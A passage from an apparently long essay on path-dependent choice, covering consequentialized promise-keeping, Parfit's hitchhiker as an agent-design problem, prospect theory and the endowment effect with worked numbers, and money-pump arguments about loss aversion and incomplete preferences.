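Another reply keeps the rule that we should bring about the best outcome but changes the ranking of outcomes. Philosophers call this consequentializing, and it amounts to redescription applied to morality. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe of taking whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory and building them into the act's consequences. If a broken promise counts as a loss of 50, breaking the promise to A is worth 1,001 − 50 = 951, less than the 1,000 from keeping it. Under a theory on which we may never break a promise, the loss has to outweigh any amount of other good.

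Giving a broken promise the same value for everyone isn't enough, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. If each broken promise is a loss of 50, Abe should break his to avoid a loss of 100, which conflicts with common sense. The usual solution is to let each person rank outcomes differently. Abe might count his own broken promise as a loss of 150, because he has a special responsibility for what he does. Even then, his ranking implies that he should break one promise today if that would keep him from breaking two of his own next week, and some people think that is wrong too.

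Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that we can recast any plausible moral theory in this way. Brown disagrees and proves a limit. He treats a moral theory as a rule that says which options are permissible for each person in each choice, where the options are whole possible worlds. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the permissible options are always the top-ranked ones. Brown proves that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

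- It gives the same answer to everyone who faces the same options.
- It always leaves at least one permissible option.
- If x is permissible and y is not in some choice that includes both, then y is never permissible when x is available.

A theory that requires Abe to keep Abe's promises and Bert to keep Bert's fails the first condition, because they would have to choose differently between the same two worlds. An absolute ban on breaking promises fails the second if someone has made two promises and can keep only one. A theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one fails the third. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the theory permits 100 but not 80. If the third option is worth 60 instead, the theory permits both 100 and 80.

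Brown's possible worlds include the past, so a theory can give the past great weight and still be consequentialist in his sense. Promise-keeping is a problem for consequentialism mainly because each person is bound only by their own promises. Brown's proof also helps answer the worry that redescription makes a theory empty. A single ranking that has to fit every person in every choice rules out quite a lot, even though any one agent's behavior maximizes something.

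Some philosophers dispute how much it rules out. Dreier replies that a theory under which people can't avoid acting wrongly is implausible anyway. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown and Portmore among others, that a consequentialist theory can forbid Abe to break his promise without giving different people different aims. Giving each person a separate ranking would also accommodate Abe's case, but Brown thinks this abandons the idea of a single good that we all ought to maximize.

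Even a ranking that gave all the right answers might get the reasons backward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ross's later objection that if we think broken promises are bad, it is only because breaking them is wrong. Consequentializers reply that our reasons to act come from our reasons to prefer some outcomes to others. On either view, the ranking doesn't make fidelity forward-looking. It needs a history utility, because whether an outcome contains a broken promise depends on what someone said earlier.

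Consequentializing is perhaps most useful when people are unsure what they owe. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses it to apply decision theory to moral duties under uncertainty. Suppose the son thinks there is a 40% chance that his father meant the house and not the cottage. Giving the house to the hospital then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20, so he should give it if the hospital would produce more than 20 extra units of good.

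### The driver who can read faces

Rawls's legislator, who looks ahead, has reason to want judges who look back. A thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that someone who designs agents may similarly have reason to want agents that look back. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. In LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is selfish and very good at reading faces. In GreaterWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he doesn't want to have to take you to small claims court, so he asks whether you can honestly say that you will pay him $1,000 once you reach town.

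An agent that cares only about its future survival and money would lose $1,000 and gain nothing by paying the driver once it reaches town. It can foresee this in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it to die.

A designer could make the agent pay in four ways. She could have it protect its reputation, so that it pays whenever later drivers would hear of a refusal and deny it lifts worth more than $1,000. She could rely on outside enforcement, but a 30% chance of losing $2,000 in court would not be enough, because the expected loss is only $600. She could make the agent value keeping its word for its own sake, so that it treats breaking a promise as being as bad as losing $5,000, whatever follows. Or she could have it hold to plans, like McClennen's resolute agent, so that it pays because paying was part of the best plan it could make in the desert.

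The designs come apart when nobody else will hear what happened and the driver won't sue:

| Design | Driver reads faces, asks $1,000 | Driver reads faces, asks $10,000 | Driver believes anyone, asks $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation or outside enforcement | Gets no ride | Gets no ride | Gets a ride, doesn't pay |
| Final value on keeping its word | Gets a ride, pays | Gets no ride | Gets a ride, pays |
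| Holding to plans | Gets a ride, pays | Gets a ride, pays | Gets a ride, doesn't pay |

If we count only survival and money, no agent does better in any of these cases than one that holds to its plans. But that agent isn't trustworthy in the ordinary sense, because when the driver believes anyone, its best plan from the start is to lie. An agent that values keeping its word as an end in itself pays the trusting driver too.

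Its weakness is the limit of $5,000. The designer could raise the limit, but an agent that would keep its word no matter what would also turn up for a trivial appointment instead of preventing a serious accident, which Ross thinks would be wrong. The designer should also penalize broken promises rather than reward kept ones, because an agent that valued each kept promise at $5,000 would keep promising to do things it was going to do anyway. With a penalty, the agent has some reason to avoid making promises, and it needs to recognize when someone has released it from one.

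Functional decision theory, developed at the research institute MIRI, gives a different reason to pay. Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that you answer the driver by predicting what your own way of deciding will lead you to do in town. If it leads you to pay, you will predict that, and you can truthfully say yes. So in town, you should treat your choice as also fixing what you predicted in the desert. This argument faces much the same doubt as McClennen's, since you have already had the ride. It also gives you no reason to pay a driver who would have believed anything you said.

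The deathbed promise shows why this matters to the person receiving a promise. A son who sticks to his plans, and who wants his father to die in peace, will plan to keep the promise if his father can tell when he is lying. If his father believes whatever he hears, the son can plan to comfort him with a lie and give the house to the hospital. A son who values keeping his word will give the friend the house in either case, unless the hospital would do far more good with it.

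## Reference points and the endowment effect

The past can also change a choice when no obligation is involved. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist who bought some Bordeaux years ago at $10 a bottle. It would now fetch $200 at auction. He drinks a bottle occasionally, but he will neither sell nor buy any at the auction price. He may value a bottle more because it is already his, which is a simpler explanation than that he happens to own exactly the number of bottles that suits him. In 1980, Thaler gave the name "endowment effect" to this pattern of people asking more to give up a thing they own than they would pay to get it.

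### Measuring value from a reference point

The usual explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. As Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain, it measures value from a reference point r instead of by total wealth. If someone ends up with y, her gain or loss is x = y − r, and its value to her is

v(x) = x^α when x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α when x is below zero.

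Because α is less than 1, the curve flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between losing $100 and losing $200 feels bigger than that between losing $1,100 and losing $1,200. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains because λ is greater than 1, and this is loss aversion. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25 from the choices of 25 graduate students. With these estimates, a gain of about $251 makes up for a loss of $100.

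That theory was about gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended it to ordinary trades by giving each good its own reference level. A person who swaps a mug for money counts a loss of one mug and a gain of some dollars, and adds up the two values.

Suppose that gaining a mug is worth exactly as much to a student as gaining $3. Her price for it then depends on where she starts:

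- As a chooser, who has neither the mug nor the money, she compares two gains. She takes the money if it is more than $3.
- As a seller, she loses the mug and gains a price p. She needs p^0.88 to be at least 2.25 × 3^0.88, so she asks for $7.54.
- As a buyer, she gains the mug and loses p. She needs 2.25 × p^0.88 to be no more than 3^0.88, so she pays at most $1.19.

Her liking for mugs is the same in all three cases. The gap arises because whatever she gives up counts 2.25 times.

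### One future, two values

When offered $5, she keeps the mug as a seller and takes the money as a chooser, although in both cases she goes home with either the mug or $5. A state utility would have to satisfy u(mug) > u($5) for the seller and u(mug) < u($5) for the chooser, which is impossible. The value function allows both choices because it gives the same future different values. Going home with the mug is worth 0 to the seller, for whom nothing has changed, and 3^0.88, or about 2.6, to the chooser.

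The seller has a mug on her desk and the chooser doesn't, but this doesn't affect what either can take home, so the difference in their choices looks path dependent. The difference would be forward-looking if the seller were going to miss the mug for weeks, since her unhappiness would be part of the future. Kahneman and colleagues report a study in which Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class and later offered everyone a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. Yet the owners hadn't rated pens as any more attractive than the others had, which suggests that they were trying to avoid the pain of giving one up.

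It is less clear that giving up the mug would have hurt. According to Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the evidence that losses feel worse than equal gains feel good is mixed, and weaker than the evidence from people's choices. The language models they tested showed little loss aversion in choice. An owner who overestimates how much she will miss her mug is making a mistake about the future. An owner who knows she won't miss it and still refuses $5 is a better example of path dependence.

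### Mugs, pens and chocolate

The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University traded tokens that the researchers would buy back at a different price for each student. If trade is free and everyone knows what a token is worth to them, about half the tokens should change hands. The researchers expected 11 trades in each round and got 12, 11 and 10.

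They then gave Cornell coffee mugs to every other student and ran four more rounds under almost the same rules. Chance had decided who got a mug, so about half the mugs should again have been sold to students who liked them more. The students made four trades in the first round and one, two and two in the next three. The typical owner wanted at least $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75, and the gap didn't narrow with practice.

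The token results make it hard to attribute the gap to the trading rules or to a general habit of asking high and offering low. Some readers still suspected that owners were exaggerating to push up the price. In another experiment, the researchers therefore used a random draw to set the price, so that nobody could gain by exaggerating. The owners' median price was $5.75 and the buyers' was $2.25.

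Sellers are also slightly richer than buyers, since they have been given a mug. To remove this difference, the researchers added a group of choosers, who could take either a mug or money at each price. These were the median prices, with the prices that the 1992 estimates predict from what the choosers did:

| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
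| Predicted from the choosers' price | $7.84 | | $1.24 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| Predicted from the choosers' price | $8.80 | | $1.39 |

The sellers came fairly close to the prediction, but the buyers paid much more than they would have if every dollar spent had counted as a loss, especially at Simon Fraser. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people don't treat the money they spend on normal purchases as a loss unless the price seems unusually high. That is plausible, but then the theory can't predict a price without a separate judgment about what counts as a loss.

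Jack Knetsch found the same reluctance without using money. He gave one class mugs for filling in a questionnaire, then offered to exchange them for a bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class got the chocolate first, and a third chose between the two. Among the students who started with a mug, 89% kept it, while 56% of those who chose freely took the mug and 10% of those who started with chocolate traded for it. Because such owners tend to refuse trades, they may be harder for a trader to exploit than they seem. Researchers have reported similar reluctance in some other primates.

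### When the gap disappears

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that people were confused about the task. In 2005 they repeated the mug experiment much as it was originally run and found the usual gap. Then they explained, with worked examples, why it is best to state one's true value when a random draw sets the price. They also gave people paid practice and kept everyone's answers anonymous. The gap then disappeared, and if anything the buyers offered slightly more than the sellers asked. In 2007 they also eliminated Knetsch's difference by removing hints that the item people had been given was special, perhaps one the experimenter had picked out for them.

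These results show that owning something doesn't automatically produce an endowment effect, but they don't show that the effect was only confusion. Plott and Zeiler changed several things together, so it is hard to know which of them mattered. The Cornell students had also understood the tokens at once, although a token has its value printed on it, and it is easier to make a mistake when deciding what a mug is worth. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden later used Plott and Zeiler's procedures and found a gap for lottery tickets but not for mugs.

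Trading experience can also weaken the endowment effect. At a sports-card show, John List gave people a piece of memorabilia and offered to swap it for another of about the same value. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with about 23% of ordinary visitors. In a later study, dealers were also willing to swap mugs and chocolate, which they didn't trade for a living. People who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers, so List encouraged a random group of people to trade more, and they became more willing to swap.

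Another explanation is that most people don't care much either way. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* describes how the marketing researcher David Gal came to think that people in the mug experiments kept what they had mostly out of inertia. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) also lists inertia as one alternative explanation of both the endowment effect and status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Inertia fits Knetsch's swaps well, because a student with no strong preference between a mug and chocolate may not bother to exchange them. It fits the selling prices less well, because the sellers had to tick a box at every price whether they sold or not, and a typical seller turned down twice what a chooser would have accepted.

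These explanations are even harder to separate outside the laboratory. In one survey, Californian electricity customers ranked six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60% ranked their own combination first, as did 58% of those with frequent power cuts. Few in either group preferred the other group's combination, even though the reliable service cost more. Kahneman and colleagues take this as a sign of status quo bias, but they accept that people used to power cuts may have learned to cope with them, which would give those customers a forward-looking reason to keep the cheaper service.

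### Expecting to keep it

A dealer who buys a card plans to sell it, so she may not see selling it as a loss. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin build on this idea in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). In their model, the reference point is what the agent recently expected to happen. Her utility is the ordinary value of the outcome, plus an amount for gains and minus an amount for losses relative to that expectation.

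Suppose a mug has an ordinary value of $4 to its owner. She counts gains at their dollar value and losses at twice that.

1. If she expected to keep the mug, keeping it is worth 4. Selling it for p is worth p, plus a gain of p, minus a loss of 2 × 4. She sells if 2p − 8 is at least 4, so she asks for $6.
2. If she expected to sell it for p, selling is worth p. Keeping it is worth 4, plus a gain of 4, minus a loss of 2p. She sells if p is at least 8 − 2p, so she accepts anything from $2.67.

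At any price between $2.67 and $6, she does what she had expected to do. Two people with identical mugs and offers can therefore choose differently just because they had different plans, and both will have predicted their own behavior correctly.

Tests of this idea have given mixed results. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave people an item and varied the chance that they would be allowed to trade it. Those with a lower chance of trading were more likely to want to keep it. In a second experiment, giving people a higher chance of getting an item raised the price they put on it by 20–30%. But when Ori Heffetz and List separated what people were given from what they expected, only what they were given seemed to matter.

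Experiments on work also disagree. Johannes Abeler and co-authors paid people to do a tedious counting task, but each person had an even chance of getting a fixed sum instead of what they had earned. People worked longer when the fixed sum was larger, and many stopped when their earnings matched it, which is what we would expect if falling short of an expected sum felt like a loss. Uri Gneezy and co-authors later varied expectations in more ways and found that effort often didn't change as the model predicts.

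Differences in how people weigh losses could account for some of this. If the mug's owner counted losses at half their dollar value instead of twice, she would ask for $3 when she expected to keep the mug and $5.33 when she expected to sell it. Her expectations would then affect her price in the opposite direction, and in a group with both kinds of people, the two effects could cancel out.

### How much do losses weigh?

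Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. They put the average at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) mentions two smaller meta-analyses with lower estimates. One found 1.31 across 17 studies of gambles, and the other found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, across 33 studies of brand choice.

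Sceptics think that researchers' choice of gambles inflates these numbers. In many experiments the possible gains run up to $40 but the losses only to $20. A loss of $15 is then close to the largest possible, while a gain of $15 is well below the largest. Lejarraga and Hertwig report that Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion with ranges like these, but not when gains and losses covered the same range. They also cite a review by Yechiam and Hochman, in which only four of 24 studies found loss aversion when people had an equal chance of winning or losing the same amount. Yechiam (2018) argues that researchers read too much into some of the early evidence.

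FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* records that Zeif and Yechiam reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion using its original method. But in five further studies with 2,001 people, which presented gains and losses symmetrically, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

Measured loss aversion also depends on the type of participant. Studies of students usually find that a large majority are loss averse, but in representative surveys of 3,000 Americans, about half were willing to take gambles that included a possible loss and would lose them money on average. An average λ close to 2 is therefore a fair summary of the published estimates, most of which come from laboratories, but a poor guide to how a particular person will treat a particular loss, especially a small one.

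### Chasing a loss

The value function can also produce a sunk cost effect, even if λ is 1, because the curve flattens out as losses grow. Suppose a farmer has spent 90 drilling for water and found none. Another attempt would cost 10 and has a 10% chance of finding water worth 100, so on average she would break even on that attempt.

If she has accepted the loss of the 90, her reference point is what she has now. Stopping is worth 0. Drilling means a 90% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of gaining 90:

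0.9 × (−2.25 × 10^0.88) + 0.1 × 90^0.88 ≈ −10.1.

She stops, and would want nearly a 25% chance of water before trying again. But if she still measures from before she began, stopping leaves her 90 down, and drilling leaves her either 100 down or back where she started:

- Stopping: −2.25 × 90^0.88 ≈ −118.0
- Drilling: 0.9 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) ≈ −116.5

Now she drills, because being 100 down feels hardly worse than being 90 down, while getting back to zero would be a great relief. She would drill even with a 9% chance of success, although drilling would then lose her 1 on average.

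How tempting this is depends on how quickly the value curve for losses flattens out. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, analyzed 812 estimates of the other parts of prospect theory. Their average for losses corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71, which gives a flatter curve than the 0.88 used here. With that exponent, the farmer would accept a chance as low as about 7%. But the estimates vary a great deal between studies, partly because researchers measure them differently, and much of the variation is unexplained.

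The same curve can explain the two football fans in the blizzard. Suppose the game is as good as gaining $18 and the cold is as bad as losing $8. For the man who won his ticket, the game has a value of 12.7 and the cold a value of −14.0, so he stays home. His friend is already down $12. If he counts the cold as a further loss on top of that, its value is only −11.4, so he goes.

This explains why people honor sunk costs but doesn't justify doing so, and it doesn't cover every case. The boat buyer who had spent 90 could stop with a loss of 90 or finish with a certain loss of 100. If she counts the money from the sale together with what she has spent, stopping is better under any value function that ranks a smaller loss above a larger one. A decision to finish would have to be explained by something else, such as a separate dislike of waste.

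### Reference points that lag behind

Whether the farmer drills again depends on how fast her reference point adjusts to her losses. Post and co-authors modeled this adjustment to explain their results from the game show *Deal or No Deal*. A contestant owns a sealed case containing an unknown prize. In each round she opens other cases, which reveals prizes she can no longer win, and then a banker offers to buy her case.

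In their model, as Cubitt and colleagues describe it, a contestant's reference point is sticky, meaning that it is a weighted average of the one she formed at the start and the one she would form if she were starting now. Suppose she first hoped for 100 but has opened the wrong cases, so that someone starting now would hope for 20. With equal weights, her reference point is 60. She can take 20 for sure or an even chance of 40 or nothing. The sure sum leaves her 40 short, and the gamble leaves her either 20 or 60 short. Because each additional loss hurts less than the one before, she prefers the gamble. Someone who had only ever hoped for 20 would see the same gamble as an even chance of gaining or losing 20 and refuse it.

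Contestants became more willing to take risks after bad luck, and also after very good luck. But bad luck leaves a contestant playing for smaller sums, and people often accept a gamble over a few dollars that they would refuse over thousands. Their response to bad luck could therefore be forward-looking, depending only on the prizes still available. The show's results can rarely separate this explanation from one based on past luck, because everyone playing the same version starts with the same list of prizes. Contestants with the same prizes left have therefore also lost the same ones, though perhaps in a different order.

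The Nottingham experiment avoided this problem. People who first had to get past a 75% risk of winning nothing should have started with low hopes. If those low hopes had lasted, winning nothing would have felt like a smaller loss, and more of them should have gambled. Slightly fewer did. However, a student's hope of winning £8 may fade faster than a contestant's hope of winning a much larger prize.

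## Whether path-dependent preferences can be exploited

A mug's owner may refuse to sell it for $5, even though she would have chosen $5 over the mug if she had owned neither. She seems easy for a trader to exploit. If a trader could use her preferences to take her money, she would have a reason to change them that didn't depend on anyone else's view of rationality.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her worse off by her own ranking. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, because she weighs prestige against salary differently in each comparison. She has contract A. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with contract A again and $60 less.

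### Selling low and buying high

The mug's owner doesn't trade in a circle like this. In the earlier example, she asked for $7.54 as a seller and would pay at most $1.19 as a buyer, so a trader who bought her mug and sold it back to her would lose at least $6.35. Similarly, someone who won't swap A for B when she has A, or B for A when she has B, can't lose anything by trading, because she never makes a trade.

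A trader could exploit the opposite attitude, giving losses less weight than gains. Suppose a collector values a mug at $4 and gives losses half as much weight as gains. He will sell his mug for anything over $2 and pay anything under $8 to get one. The trader can buy his mug for $3, sell it back for $7, and repeat the trades.

Loss aversion rules out this kind of two-way swap, but it doesn't rule out every longer loop. Preferences that depend on a reference point form a cycle if there is a list of options x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ such that the agent prefers x₂ when she has x₁, prefers x₃ when she has x₂, and so on, until she prefers x₁ when she has xₙ. Her reference point has to move as she trades, because with a fixed one the value function would give each option a single number, and the numbers couldn't keep rising around the loop. Economists including Munro and Sugden (2003), Sagi, and Masatlioglu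 and Ok (in *Rational choice with status quo bias*) have looked for conditions that exclude such cycles.

In prospect theory, whether a cycle is possible depends on how loss aversion compares with the flattening of the value curve. Suppose someone has several goods, and a unit of each matters equally to her. In each trade she gives up one unit of one good and receives 1/k of a unit of each of the k others. Once she has given up a unit of every good, she is back where she started. Using the value function from the last section, she accepts each trade if

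k × (1/k)^α > λ, or k^(1 − α) > λ.

If α is 1, the curve doesn't flatten and no loop of any kind is possible, because her gains and losses around the loop are equal and the losses weigh more. If α is less than 1, many small gains feel better than one large gain of the same total size, and enough of them can outweigh the loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, she would need at least 861 other goods, so the loop is hardly a practical danger. If λ were instead 1.31, one of the lower estimates, she would need only ten.

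She could also avoid the loop by looking ahead. Even the professor would stop after the first swap if she knew all three offers in advance, because she would rather keep C than end up paying for A. But Gustafsson shows that foresight doesn't always help. Suppose the dean first asks for $20 to let her keep contract A without further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that too, he will let her choose between A and C. She knows she would choose C at the end, so she would accept B first. Since she prefers A to B even after paying $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for free. This argument assumes that her preferences stay the same throughout, so it doesn't apply directly to someone whose reference point moves with each trade.

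### Keeping what you can't compare

A rival explanation of the owner's behavior, which doesn't involve losses, is that she has no settled view of what the mug is worth. She may prefer the mug to $1 and $8 to the mug, but be unable to say which she prefers for sums in between. Her preferences are then incomplete, and when she can't compare two things, she keeps the one she has. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule in 1986. He suggested that people who don't know the odds they face should leave the status quo only for something better under every set of odds they consider possible.

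In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler describes people with conflicting attitudes who approve a change only when all of those attitudes favor it. He thinks this habit protects them, because people who chose arbitrarily whenever they lacked a preference could trade away things they value, such as money. Sticking to the status quo is the most obvious way to prevent that. Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (2012) also derives status quo bias from incomplete preferences, along with people's tendency to put off decisions.

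The two explanations make different predictions about people who own nothing. The psychologists Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie tested this in a study reported with *Choices Without Preferences*. They showed 470 students a picture of a mug and asked each of them for one of four cutoffs:

| Situation | Question | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines owning the mug | Above what price would you sell it? | $11.23 |
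| Imagines choosing between the mug and money | Above what sum would you take the money? | $9.50 |
| Imagines choosing between the mug and money | Below what sum would you take the mug? | $7.36 |
| Imagines being able to buy the mug | Below what price would you buy it? | $7.02 |

The students who were choosing had nothing to lose, so loss aversion doesn't explain the difference between their two cutoffs. But if they were unsure what the mug was worth, they might have hesitated to choose either way between about $7 and $10. The difference between their cutoffs is good evidence that part of the usual gap between sellers and buyers isn't caused by ownership. Ownership may still add to the gap, since the one between sellers and buyers was about twice as large as the choosers', though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. The mugs were also imaginary, and a student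 who is asked for a cutoff may add a safety margin.

A person could also favor the status quo without being unsure of anything. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that this is sometimes fully rational and discusses the view that we have special reason to preserve valuable things that already exist.

### How to lose a signing bonus

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off if she doesn't keep the status quo. The woman choosing between law and music is an example. Call the law job with the $100 signing bonus A, the same job without it A-minus, and the music job, which she can't rank against either, B. If she trades A for B and then B for A-minus, she loses $100, though neither trade went against her preferences. This couldn't happen if she thought the two careers exactly equally good, because then even a small bonus would make her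 prefer A to B, and she would refuse the first trade.

Gustafsson points out that this isn't a very good exploitation scheme. The agent doesn't have to make the second swap, and if she stops at B, the trader may have gained nothing. But she can still end up with less than she could have had, even if she knew both offers in advance.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple rule to prevent exploitation, which is never to take an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. The woman has turned down A, so she refuses A-minus and becomes a musician. A second woman who had only ever had the music job could accept A-minus. The two women have the same job and the same offer, and can expect the same future from each choice, so the rule makes choices path-dependent in the strict sense, and here that path dependence prevents a loss.

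Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. X is worse than A, so the rule tells her to take Y. If she preferred X to Y, then by transitivity Y would also be worse than A. She would then have known that turning down A could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept A.

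The rule works less well when she can't foresee her options. Suppose she swaps A for B, the orchestra goes bankrupt, and she has to choose between A-minus and unemployment. Both are worse than A, so the rule forbids both. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen avoids this problem by using the past only to break ties. She first drops any plan that is worse than another plan still open to her. If several remain, she avoids those that are worse than a plan that was open to her earlier. After the bankruptcy, she drops unemployment because it is worse than A-minus, and takes A-minus.

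### Is a rejected offer a sunk cost?

Gustafsson thinks that when the woman chooses between B and A-minus, the fact that she turned down A is "just a sunk cost", and only her preferences among the remaining options should guide her. This principle, separability, implies that taking A-minus over B is no mistake. He therefore concludes that the mistake was to give up A, since that could lead to A-minus but not to anything she prefers to A.

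But an agent who is cautious in this way is open to a scheme that doesn't rely on luck. Suppose that bonuses of up to $200 don't help the woman compare the two careers, and that she receives these offers in order:

1. She can take the law job with a $100 bonus, or go on.
2. She can take the law job with no bonus, or go on.
3. She can take the music job with a $100 bonus, or go on.
4. She must choose between the law job with a $200 bonus and the music job with no bonus.

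She reasons backward from the last choice, where she might take either job. So she should stop at the third offer, because if she went on she could lose the music bonus and couldn't get anything she prefers. This means that if she reaches the second offer, she will end up with either the law job and no bonus or the music job and $100, and she might choose either. So she should accept the first offer, because if she went on she could lose the law bonus and couldn't get anything she prefers. She gets the law job with $100, when she could have had it with $200 by waiting.

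Thornley's rule solves this problem too. If she turned down the law job with a $100 bonus, she would refuse it with no bonus, and she would do the same with the music job. So continuing can never leave her with the same job on worse terms, and she can hold out for the $200.

Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to a plan and rejects all of them as replies to his argument. Under the one closest to Thornley's rule, an agent follows her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He admits that following a plan this way doesn't in itself conflict with separability. But he objects to the claim that rationality requires it, because he can't see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan when she prefers neither option.

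An agent who always looks back never chooses an option when she prefers another that is still available, and she never loses the bonus. Gustafsson would still say that she shouldn't have given up A, even if she was certain that she would later refuse A-minus, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will actually do later. But it can depend on what she has good reason to expect, as he accepts elsewhere. If she knows that she will refuse A-minus, swapping A for B carries no risk.

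The comparison with sunk costs is also misleading. The football fan who drives through a blizzard to use his $12 ticket gives up a warm evening that he would otherwise prefer, whereas the woman who refuses A-minus doesn't give up anything she prefers to what she keeps.

### Sticking to an arbitrary choice

In *Choices without preferences* (2025), Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie build a more general theory on this idea. They separate a person's preferences from the policy she uses when her preferences don't settle what to do. One good policy is to keep the status quo. Another is to treat her own arbitrary choices as precedents. If she once picked music over law for no reason, she picks it again next time, and she also respects what her past choices together imply.

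They apply the theory to sunk costs as well as to the endowment effect. Someone who has picked one of two projects she can't compare has a reason to stay with it, because switching back and forth could leave her with something worse than she began with. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) illustrates Müller-Trede's view with John le Carré, whose publisher kept buying his novels until the third became a bestseller. That success makes persistence look wiser than it may have been. A publisher who expects a writer to improve also has an ordinary forward-looking reason to wait.

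The theory also covers only choices between options that the agent can't rank. The boat buyer can rank her options because she loses 10 by finishing the boat and nothing more by stopping, so no policy for arbitrary choices gives her a reason to finish.

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie compared the policies in a computer simulation. Each simulated agent had two goods, which scored between 0 and 1 on two attributes, and it ranked one good above another only if that good scored higher on both. In each of 50 rounds, it could swap one of its goods for a new one. The researchers ran the simulation a million times for each pair of policies, giving both agents the same offers, and counted how often one agent's goods ended up better than the other's by their shared preferences.

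Agents that chose at random between unranked goods often did worse than agents that kept the status quo or followed precedents. They beat agents that kept the status quo only 0.24% of the time, and never beat agents that followed precedents. Following precedents also had a tiny advantage over keeping the status quo, winning 0.34% of the time and never losing, but this advantage depends on memory. When agents had a 1% chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, the status quo policy sometimes won, and it won much more often when the chance was 10%.

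The tiny advantage probably comes from a missed opportunity that the researchers credit to Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*. Suppose an agent has A and B, which it can't compare. It can swap A for a slightly better version of B, and then swap B for a slightly better version of A. An agent that always keeps the status quo refuses both swaps, because it can't rank the goods in either swap. Accepting both would have given it better versions of both goods. Nobody has exploited this agent, but its policy has left it worse off by its own preferences.

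### Markets that pass up gains

The AI researcher John Wentworth once argued that a market can be impossible to exploit even if no utility function describes its behavior. Traders refuse deals that would hurt them, so their trades never form a cycle. But they may also refuse to move in either direction between two allocations, and which trades they accept depends on who has come to own what.

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, replied that such a market misses gains that competent traders would find a way to take. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both, and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off. Soares agrees that many real systems miss gains like this, but he doubts that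 highly capable ones would.

Soares changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
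| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either of the other toppings. This is the same pattern as A, A-minus and B. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

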